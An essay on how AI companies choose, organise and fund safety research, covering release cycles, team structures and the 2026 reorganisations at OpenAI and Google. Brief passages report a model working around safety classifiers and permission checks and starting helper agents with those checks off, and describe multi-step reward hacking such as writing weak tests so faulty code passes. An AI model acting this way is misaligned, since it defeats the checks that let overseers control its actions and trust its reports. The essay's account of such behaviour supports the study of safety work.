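# How AI companies choose safety research when it must serve their products

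## What is safety research in an AI company, and what does a product need from it?

Safety research in an AI company is work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, all employ safety researchers. They also have product groups, which build, launch and maintain services such as ChatGPT or Gemini and are responsible for their use, revenue and reliability. Research teams mainly produce new knowledge and methods. Some safety researchers work within a product or model group, while others work in separate teams with their own managers and budget.

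*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives three commercial reasons for a company to pay for safety research: a good safety record attracts staff and customers, the law may require certain precautions, and some safety research also improves the product. The paper leaves out the values of founders and employees because it was unclear how they would affect the choice of projects. It also finds no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable, so any figure for a company's safety spending depends on what is counted as safety research.

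### One release cycle

A release cycle runs from training a model through testing and launch to monitoring it in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, splits the process into six stages and notes that in practice they overlap. A recent release gives the stages some substance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes how the company trained, tested and restricted one new model. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report its tests and safeguards.)

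Staff first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. They then begin pre-training, the first large training run, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A product group wants this run to produce a broadly capable model on schedule, because repeating a run of that size is expensive. Safety researchers can contribute most before the run begins, when they can build filters that remove examples of dangerous knowledge from the data so the model is less likely to learn it.

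Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Staff train it on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. The product group wants a model that follows instructions and rarely refuses harmless requests (false refusals). Safety researchers supply the examples and reward schemes that teach the model what to decline. The two groups often want the same thing at this stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on human raters' preferences between answers, began as a safety technique, and Delaney and colleagues point out that it also made models more helpful to users.

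Before launch, the product group needs to know whether the model can ship, when, and with which safeguards. Safety researchers run evaluations to find out. For example, Anthropic tested snapshots of Fable 5.1 taken during training, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. A safeguard or test that must be in place before release is called a launch requirement. For the most serious risks, these requirements come from a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. Twelve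 companies published or updated one in 2025.

Tests before launch do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real work. A company must decide whether to launch a model, but its researchers often can't give a definite yes or no.

The system a company launches includes the model, an interface, tools and filters. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. For the public version, a product group wants safeguards that stop misuse, don't interfere with ordinary customers, and add little computation or delay to each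 request. Researchers supply classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers, and measure how often they make mistakes. For cybersecurity, Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would block some harmless work. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

Customers notice such choices. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter post about the earlier model, described its filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. When a filter triggered, an older model took over the request. The post quoted Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions had no such handover. The estimate doesn't show how many of the remaining sessions were harmless, which a product group would most like to know.

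Monitoring continues as long as people use the system. The product group watches usage and complaints, and wants faults fixed without another long training run. Safety researchers look for misuse and for behaviour that nobody thought to test. Monitoring can also start before the public launch. While Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases, and a few in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

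### Four distances from a product

The safety work closest to a product is repairing faults in a finished model. Claude Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing its chat service's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It left fixing the model itself to the training of future releases. Changing a system prompt takes little time, but it protects only people who use the model through that service.

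Researchers working slightly further ahead build safeguards for the next release. When Google prepared to let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, it added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the first model proposes and blocks any that do not fit the user's intent. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists it among several protections for that launch, along with a rule that a person must confirm payments and social media posts. The designers knew which product they were protecting and roughly what could go wrong with it.

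Some safety research produces general methods that aren't designed for any single product. One example is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which Google DeepMind's safety researchers developed to address reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Some hacks take several steps. For instance, a coding model might first write weak tests so that faulty code passes them later. MONA rewards each step without counting what later steps earn, so the model gains nothing by setting up a later hack, even one the overseer could never have spotted. This alone would produce a model unable to plan, so the overseer also rewards steps that look promising for the long run. The model therefore still has an incentive to pursue plans whose value a person can foresee. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) presents MONA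 as an alternative to making the overseer stronger.

The safety research furthest from current products is about systems that do not yet exist. In December 2025, Google researchers examined the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, could emerge as a network of specialised agents instead of one powerful model. They recommended controlled markets for agents, circuit breakers and oversight of the agents' collective behaviour. Product groups cannot install these circuit breakers yet because nobody has built the markets.

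Projects also move along this scale. Google DeepMind's researchers got probes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, and the company now uses them against misuse in Gemini. Shah and Farquhar call this "quite a complex change in production" because it touched many parts of the company's infrastructure. They credit the company's frontier safety framework with getting the work started well before anyone needed it.

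### Understanding and use

In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote that basic research proceeds without thought of practical ends, and that applied work drives out pure research when the two mix. Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, rejected the idea that they must conflict, citing Louis Pasteur, who founded microbiology while working on disease and spoilage. In his lecture *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes observed that Pasteur would belong at both ends of a single line from basic to applied research. So he replaced the line with two questions, whether a wish for fundamental understanding inspires the research and whether considerations of use inspire it. The answers give four quadrants, and the safety examples fit into them as follows.

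| | Use is not a motive | Use is a motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding is a motive** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr): explaining "grokking" | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur): MONA; the study of AGI as a network |
| **Understanding is not a motive** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison): the system prompt repair; the User Alignment Critic |

The table's example for Bohr's quadrant, an explanation of grokking, comes from outside the four distances because none of them has a clear case. Grokking is when a neural network suddenly begins to solve new examples, long after it has memorised its training examples. In a 2025 Google DeepMind recruiting post, Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety team, cited his team's explanation of grokking as an example from when he thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important.

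The study of networked AGI is hard to classify because it serves no product. It still differs from Bohr's work, because the researchers plainly wanted to prevent harm, and Stokes counted needs of society, such as a treatment for rabies, as uses. Research can therefore aim at a use without serving a product. A company that overlooks this will misclassify research on future risks as driven only by curiosity.

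The unnamed quadrant holds research that seeks neither general explanations nor applications, such as systematically recording birds' markings for a field guide. Klahr (2019) points out in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* that Stokes ranked no quadrant above the others, although many people who cite him treat Pasteur's quadrant as the best. Stokes's scheme therefore does not support a manager who wants every safety project to serve both science and a product.

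An example from Stokes suggests why a company might be a good place for fundamental work. Irving Langmuir studied the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric, which no scientist had seen before industry produced them. He won a Nobel Prize for the physics, and his work laid the basis for valuable company patents. Similarly, the behaviour of large language models did not exist before the technology did, and the people with the fullest access to the newest models work for the companies that make them.

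### Deadlines, measures and audiences

Safety research can be valuable in two ways. Academic importance is the value of a result to the research field, which an explanation of grokking can have even if no product uses it. Product impact is a change in a released system that someone can trace to a piece of research. A rewritten system prompt can have product impact without academic importance. The Gemini probes have product impact, and the team also published what it learned from building them, so other researchers can judge the findings.

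The main difficulty is that researchers and product groups have different deadlines, measures of success and audiences. A product's deadline can be very short. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026 and the model launched on 1 September, at most three months later. In the interview transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah puts his team's usual horizon at "somewhere between three months and five years". Only the shortest of those projects could start and finish in the three months before a launch like Fable 5.1's. The others have to be ready beforehand or wait for a later model.

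Product groups and safety researchers also judge success differently. A product group can measure blocked attacks, false refusals, delay and revenue for its current model. A researcher wants to know whether a result is true and whether it will hold for the next model, and a successful launch doesn't establish either. The product group answers to customers, while a researcher may be writing for other laboratories or for governments. Farquhar and Shah (2026) say in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their team tries to anticipate the technical tools that regulation will need. Such tools may have to be standardised and work across rival companies' models, which a single launch doesn't require.

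The same team has changed its mind about how closely it should work with a product. For years it avoided the Gemini groups' current priorities, which "consumed a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks". By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar thought that today's models probably resemble the future systems that will speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models should carry over to those systems. They also wanted to be prepared in case near-future Gemini models drive that research. They concede that the old focus probably made the team late to useful work on present systems, though they still list attention to much more capable systems among the team's distinguishing traits. The team is describing itself, partly to attract recruits, but its admission that it was probably late deserves some weight because it is unflattering.

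Moving safety research closer to products also creates problems. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Shah said that his team's bottleneck had shifted from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things into a complicated organisation. A safety feature in Gemini has to satisfy hundreds of interacting constraints, and changing one thing affects others unpredictably.

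### Responsible AI and frontier safety

Many companies call their work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products "responsible AI". Frontier or AGI safety concerns severe harm from the most capable models, present and future, such as help with weapons or the loss of human control. Companies do not always separate the two. Google, for example, covers content rules, protections for teenagers and AGI in one report on responsible AI. The research behind the two areas is much more divided.

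*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords to sort papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into "safety" and "ethics". The ethics category overlaps heavily with responsible AI. The study found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category, but the split is less stark than this makes it seem, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both. The study also excluded preprints, where companies publish much of their safety work.

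Studies of how practitioners work cover responsible AI much more than frontier safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI practitioners, 106 of which used interviews. These studies record what staff say about their training, tools and managers. Evidence about frontier safety comes more from published papers, system cards and teams' accounts of their own work. Findings from one field may not apply to the other. The review reports that responsible AI practitioners often lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do the job well. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team said in 2025 that it had executive sponsorship and enough computing power for all its projects, and was short mainly of people.

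## Should safety researchers work inside the teams that build the product?

An AI company can keep its safety researchers in a separate team or embed them in the group that builds a model or product. It can also have a central safety group that employs the researchers and lends some of them to product teams. The choice determines who controls a researcher's goals, money and career, and who hears their objections before a launch.

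### Separate, embedded and mixed teams

In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was separate from its product teams. It worked on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The leaders of a team like this choose its questions and judge the answers as research. They can object to a launch, but someone senior to both them and the product group has to settle the argument. According to Fortune (2024), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, frequently had to settle disputes between safety researchers and the commercial team.

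Embedded researchers take their goals from the host team's plan and work within its budget. They hear about design decisions early and can often change them in an ordinary conversation. But their objections to a launch go first to the manager who reviews their work, and that manager is also responsible for getting the model out on time. It also matters which team hosts them. The people who train a model and the people who run the service built on it may work for different executives, so a researcher who sits with the trainers can still have little contact with the product team.

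In the mixed form, a central safety group lends researchers to a product group. The central group keeps its long-term agenda, and the product group sets the researchers' task during the loan. A researcher on loan can raise objections with a manager outside the product group, but also has two bosses, who may want different things in the week before a launch.

| | Separate team | Embedded team | Mixed form |
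|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets goals** | The team's own leaders | The model or product group | The central group, except during a loan |
| **Who pays** | A research or safety budget | The host group | The central group pays salaries; the host often adds engineers and computing |
| **Who judges performance** | Research managers | The host group's managers | Central managers, after asking the host |
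| **Who can delay a launch** | A senior executive, if the team persuades one | The head of the host group, or that person's boss | The head of the host group, or an executive to whom the central group appeals |

These are simplified types, and a company can place the power over launches elsewhere. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had put all its safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. A company with such a committee could embed every safety researcher in product teams and still have launches reviewed from outside those teams. But the committee would still get most of its evidence from the embedded researchers, so their reporting line would affect what it heard.

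### The customer-contractor principle

Governments and industrial firms argued about the same choice long before AI companies did. In 1971 Victor Rothschild, a scientist advising the British government, proposed running its applied research on a "customer-contractor" basis. The Spectator (1971) explained that the customer says what it wants and pays for it, and the contractor does the work if it can. Until then the government had given unconditional funding for applied research to the research councils, the public bodies that fund British science. *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (Parker, 2016) describes how Rothschild wanted to transfer those funds to government departments, each with a chief scientist who would act as its "proxy customer" and commission the research.

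People who invoke Rothschild's principle may forget its limits. Rothschild accepted that most basic research should stay outside it. A speaker in the House of Lords, in Hansard's *Government Research and Development*, estimated that the research councils would keep direct control of more than £75 million a year out of about £109 million. The speaker also noted Rothschild's view that a customer without scientific training needs scientists' help even to say what research it needs.

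Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, told Parliament in December 1971 that the government thought the principle should apply to applied research (Hansard, 1971). Spokesmen for the research councils resisted furiously because they feared for their independence. The government adopted the proposals anyway, in a slightly weakened form, according to The Spectator (1973). A speaker in the Lords later defended the reform as a promotion for scientists, since chief scientists could now sit at the top of a ministry and deal directly with researchers, answering only to the minister (Hansard, 1977).

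In an AI company, the obvious customer is the product group. Rothschild's principle suits some safety work well, because a product group that wants a classifier with fewer false refusals can describe what it needs and will notice if the classifier doesn't work. The principle suits other work badly, because nobody commissions research on a danger they haven't thought of. Product groups also have a conflict of interest that Rothschild's departments faced less often. A department that pays for research on a new antibiotic wants the antibiotic, but a product group may not want the result of a safety evaluation it pays for, since that result may be a reason not to launch.

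A partial remedy might be to adapt Rothschild's idea of a chief scientist. A company could give each product group a senior safety scientist who commissions research on the group's behalf and reports to someone senior to the group's leader. This would be a version of the mixed form. The British debate offers little evidence on how well it would work, because the two sides argued mainly about who should control the money.

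### Central and divisional laboratories

Economists have tried to measure the effect of where firms put their researchers. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared centralised research with research run by a firm's divisions. They expected centralised research to have a larger and broader influence on later technology, because a central laboratory makes it easier to coordinate work across the firm. They also expected central researchers to search further from what the firm already knew. According to Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022), the study found that centralised firms searched more broadly and had a broader impact.

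In *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, Arora, Belenzon and Rios distinguished patents owned by the inventing unit from those owned by headquarters. They also compared firms with and without a central laboratory. Central research was more scientific, broader in scope and technically more influential. Decentralised firms spent less on research and got fewer patents for their spending, but their sales grew faster and the stock market valued them more highly.

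Neither study shows that moving researchers would change what they produce. Firms choose their own structure, so the difference in results may come partly from the kind of firm. Arora and colleagues found central research more often in firms with complex technologies and a narrow range of businesses, a description that fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), who studied firms that changed structure, make a similar criticism of earlier work, which compared firms without following them through a reorganisation and so could not reveal the mechanism. One likely mechanism, which Yang and colleagues draw from this line of research, is that researchers in centralised firms are better connected, so knowledge from one part of the firm reaches people who can combine it with something else.

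For safety work, these findings give modest support to keeping a central group that develops general methods. Several products might use a method like MONA, which trains against multi-step reward hacking, but no single product team would commission it. The findings are much less helpful about putting a method into a product, since Yang and colleagues point out that this literature almost ignores development. They also leave out the most contentious part of a safety researcher's job, persuading a company to hold something back, which may be the researcher's main contribution but isn't an invention that a patent would record.

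### Google's hybrid model

Google integrated research with engineering more closely than most companies. In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, Google staff members Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) wrote that the company deliberately blurred the line between the two. A single team would typically explore an idea, write production code from the first day and then help run the service. Google rarely built elaborate prototypes, because they delayed improvements for users. It broke long projects into measurable steps, each of which might have commercial value of its own.

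People and projects moved both ways between research and engineering. Engineers produced research while solving their own problems, as they did with MapReduce, a system for processing data across many machines. The research group built Google Translate and ran it. Researchers also developed techniques for recognising audio and video, which YouTube's engineers turned into a product, and they designed advertising algorithms jointly with the advertising teams. Work on YouTube recommendations began among engineers and moved to a research team, where it could have more time and a deeper technical basis.

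Spector and colleagues placed Google's work in two of Stokes's quadrants, use-inspired basic research and pure applied research. They acknowledged that researchers so close to users could "get drawn in and miss new developments", and that the model probably favoured incremental work. They compared it to hill-climbing, in which each step has to lead upwards, and said it might fail where progress needed large leaps in very different directions. To offset these risks, Google invited visiting academics, encouraged publication and supported a few radical projects, including self-driving cars.

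Spector and colleagues describe their own company and don't compare it with other firms, so the paper can't show that the hybrid model caused Google's successes. It is still useful for safety because it explains why integration was attractive. Google could put a small improvement in front of users and quickly learn whether it worked. A safety team trying to reduce false refusals can do much the same. But a team trying to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon can't test its safeguards by releasing the model and counting the failures. It needs staged attacks, tests by experts and a judgement about events that have never happened. Quick feedback from users can even mislead such a team, because ordinary customers won't complain about a safeguard that does nothing.

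The YouTube recommendations project is probably the best part of the model to copy. Safety staff often start with a quick fix in one product and find that the problem is more general. If the company can move the project and the person working on it to a central group, that person can work on the cause.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has broken up several specialist teams since 2024. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 after both its leaders left. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned, it moved the staff of his AGI Readiness team to other teams. Early in 2026 it also reassigned the seven people in its mission alignment team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls mission alignment Superalignment's successor. That may overstate the continuity, since Platformer describes the mission alignment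 team's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission.

The July 2026 reorganisation was larger. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who went from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job. Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Wired broke the story on 10 July, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quoted much of Chen's reasoning from Wired's report.

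Chen gave two reasons for the change. OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them after shorter cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The change moved them closer to the people who develop models, but not into the ChatGPT business, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was taking over at about the same time.

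Shorter cycles strengthen the case for involving safety staff early, because there is little time to fix a fault found at the end. But they also increase the pressure on whoever has to decide whether to delay. Under the new arrangement, Glaese was responsible for both research and safety. She could settle some disagreements quickly, but others might never hear about them.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February,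 moved to studying AI that improves itself.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August and acknowledged it should have asked for comment first. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. TNW noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

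In both accounts, specialists lead separate subjects, despite the word "disbanded". The accounts differ over whether those specialists still form a team, which matters because some dangers cross subjects. For example, a model that is good at hacking could also escape the controls on its biological knowledge. TNW's original article argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's reply weakens that argument, because Jain could have that overview. It is harder to know from outside whether she has the staff and time for it, or how often her view prevails over the research schedule.

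Other changes make it hard to judge the reorganisation by what followed. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at the company, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left soon afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also relayed a Wired report that the alignment teams were going through a messy reorganisation. OpenAI was preparing to go public and had told staff to focus on its core business. In early August it slowed work on a model whose hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so delays were still possible under the new structure.

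### Google in 2026

Google moved in nearly the opposite direction. In April 2024 it had transferred the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

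The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, reports that members of the team thought the move would compromise the independence of their research. They also expected to lose access to the work of Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

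Google said that the move would not harm its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is a reasonable argument for a central group, because staff who test for similar risks can share methods and apply one standard to every product. But it isn't a reason to put the group in global affairs, and refusing to let worried staff transfer is unlikely to reassure them.

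The timing suggests a wider reorganisation drove the change. Earlier in August, Demis Hassabis had given up day-to-day management of DeepMind, according to messages to staff from him and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which the company published. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted Pichai's message that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". A leader with that instruction might well want a laboratory with fewer duties. The researchers who remained in DeepMind could still work on safety, but a large group of testers would now have to ask another division for what they needed.

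Google had put a review team in global affairs before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a report that first appeared in Wired, describes how a responsible innovation group known as RESIN stopped the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes, even though most projects did not have to consult it. In 2022 Google moved RESIN into the compliance unit of global affairs and described the change as "more centralized governance". Some members feared the move would skew their work. Google later split the group up.

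RESIN's record shows that reviewers outside a product group can stop a release, but that their influence can depend on product groups choosing to ask them. The Google researchers who moved to global affairs in 2026 worried about both access and independence, and they had reason to. Global affairs is further from the models, and its staff argue Google's case to governments, which an alarming test result could make harder. At OpenAI, critics also feared a loss of independence, but their concern was that safety researchers would be too close to the people who build models.

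### Earlier influence or more independence?

Much of the case for integration is about timing. Safety researchers can ask for changes to the training data only if they know about a training run before it starts. If they first see a model just before launch, they have little time to test it. Fortune reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o in 2024. An embedded researcher is more likely to know the schedule and can start preparing tests while the model is still in training.

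Working close to product developers also helps safety researchers ask better questions. Google's responsibility staff made this argument when they asked to stay near Gemini's developers. Rohin Shah's AGI safety team at DeepMind similarly concluded that its earlier distance from Gemini's priorities probably made it start useful work late. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where a company files warnings without acting on them. Engineers find it harder to dismiss a warning from a test they helped design.

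Defenders of separation doubt that a researcher can be frank with a manager who wants to launch. TNW summarises the critics' view that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Even if they hide nothing, researchers who share a deadline with forty colleagues may come to believe that a doubtful result is acceptable, or may save an objection for something worse.

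A separate team also protects time for research. Spector and colleagues' warning that researchers "get drawn in" applies with some force to safety, where there is always another urgent fault to repair. A named team also gives everyone somewhere to direct objections. Regulators and reporters can ask what it concluded, and its leader can't easily claim that someone else made the decision.

Separate safety teams at OpenAI have not lasted. Superalignment had its own leaders and a promise of computing power, but the company dissolved it in the year after announcing it. A separate budget protects researchers only while senior executives want it to. Embedding researchers in product teams has the same weakness, but it is harder for outsiders to see. They noticed when OpenAI broke up Superalignment, but if a product group gradually gave its safety researchers other work, the change probably wouldn't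 make the news because no team would be dissolved.

The arguments for and against embedding safety researchers in product teams apply best to different jobs. Building a safeguard requires constant contact with the people whose system it has to fit, and a researcher in another division will waste a lot of time. Judging whether the safeguard is good enough to launch is closer to an audit, so it helps if the researcher's manager has no stake in the launch date. Work on systems several years away needs protection from urgent requests to build or assess safeguards. This favours having embedded staff build safeguards and a central group assess them, with guaranteed access to the model and a route to the chief executive. That way, no one has to design a safeguard, meet the deadline and also judge whether the result is safe. However, the evidence for this arrangement is thin, and a small company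 may not have enough experts to fill both roles.

### Assessors from outside

Companies have also begun to combine access with independence by admitting outside evaluators. In 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff study OpenAI's models from within the company but remain employed by their own organisations.

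Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms on which Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They get access to unreleased models, relevant training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to some researchers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

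Mowshowitz and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, both welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

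The restrictions matter because much of the benefit of embedding researchers comes from informal conversation. An employee can hear at lunch that a test was harder to run than the report suggests, while an assessor who may speak only to approved people often won't learn about a problem until someone has decided to write it down. Outside assessors are a useful check on a company's own safety staff, but these restrictions make them a poor replacement.

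### Comparing the arrangements

The reorganisations at OpenAI and Google offer a better test than comparing two companies at one moment, because each company can serve as its own baseline. Argyres and colleagues' study of firms that changed structure is a reasonable template. A researcher could compare the year before each reorganisation with the year after, recording when safety staff first got access to each model, what they objected to, who ruled on their objections and what happened to the launch.

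If Chen is right, OpenAI's safety staff should now get models earlier and cause more changes during training, and fewer serious faults should turn up after release. His critics would expect staff to raise fewer objections, or executives to overrule more of them, while outsiders keep finding faults. At Google, if the responsibility team's fears are justified, access to Gemini models should come later and tests should miss risks that the developers already knew about. If Google's account is right, testing should become more consistent across products.

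A fall in objections could mean that researchers were fixing problems before anyone needed to object, or that they had stopped expecting an answer. Outside assessors could help distinguish these explanations by testing the same models without seeing the internal results. Early repair would be the more likely explanation if they found few serious faults, but if they found many that the company's staff had known about and never formally raised, the reporting line would be a likely reason.

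Even then, departures, faster releases and more capable models would complicate the comparison. Following individual researchers as well as teams would help. Records of researchers who moved from a separate team to an embedded one could show whether they spent a smaller share of their time on work beyond the next release, and whether more of their work was used in a model. The records would also have to include projects that managers turned down, since a team's published work doesn't include what it no longer had time to try.

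## How does a safety project get chosen and funded?

A safety project needs staff, and most projects on large models also need a lot of computing power. Projects get these resources in five main ways: a researcher persuades colleagues, a frontier safety framework makes the work a launch requirement, an incident makes it urgent, a law or a customer requires it, or executives assign the resources. Many projects benefit from more than one of these. For example, Google DeepMind's probes came out of interpretability research that the team had chosen for itself, and the company's framework then helped get them into Gemini.

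### Persuading colleagues

In early 2025 Rohin Shah described how his AGI safety team at Google DeepMind chose its work. He generally didn't assign people to topics. Researchers could work on what they liked if they convinced him that the project had a decent "theory of change", a plausible account of how the work would end up reducing harm. They also had to find enough collaborators to move at a reasonable pace. Staff working on Google's frontier safety framework had somewhat less choice, presumably because someone has to run the required tests.

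Shah guessed that his own opinions still drove about half of the team's priorities, through his formal authority, his arguments and other people's deference to him. He called the figure a "completely made up number".

Shah prefers "roofshots" to moonshots, which aim at a breakthrough. A roofshot is simple or even obvious work that makes systems a good deal safer. The hard part is seeing early that someone will need it and then doing it well. Shah expected a steady run of roofshots to achieve more than a moonshot would, and sooner. The term covers more ambitious work than it suggests. He counted MONA as a series of roofshots, along with research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge find the flaws.

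His goals for 2025 fit this preference. He listed six and guessed that the team would achieve four or five of them in spirit, a higher success rate than anyone expects from moonshots. By July 2026 the team had published the safety roadmap on his list, and its probes were in use. Another goal was to show that debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic task. Shah and Farquhar wrote that month that the team hadn't yet published its recent debate experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether it met that goal.

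Shah also wanted projects to pass at least one of two tests. The first, likely integration, is that it should be fairly clear that Google DeepMind will eventually want to use the result. The result doesn't have to be ready for the next release, but researchers should work with that use in mind. The second test is whether the project needs something that only a leading AI company has, such as huge amounts of compute, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge of how companies build them.

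He used to think the team should just work on whatever seemed most important. It hired very talented people, so it could expect to do better than most other groups on almost any question, and he still believed this in 2025. But he had noticed that plenty of important work passed at least one of his two tests, and that the work that failed both didn't look far more important.

This is an argument from comparative advantage. Suppose Shah's team can explain grokking better than a university can. The university can still explain it but can't put a monitor into Gemini, so it makes sense for the team to build the monitor and leave grokking to the university. When somebody wanted to do important work that passed neither test, Shah was more likely to suggest doing it with outside researchers. The argument depends on his judgement that the excluded work isn't much more important. If one neglected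 question mattered ten times as much as the rest, the team should probably work on it anyway.

In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wrote that the team's thinking about research was "mostly unchanged" since 2025, but more of its work was now practical. They expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementing its research, mainly in aligning Gemini models and in "control", which means monitoring and restricting AI systems in case they are misaligned. The team had also taken on more continuing responsibilities, so it had less freedom to adapt to the people it hired. For example, staff who maintain a monitor in daily use have less time for a colleague's new idea.

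Researchers may also drop a project because of poor results. In 2024 the team's interpretability work centred on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal signals into parts that people can understand. Shah and Farquhar report that researchers tried it on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. They now measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problem they want to solve. A team that judged the technique only by its scientific interest might have kept going longer.

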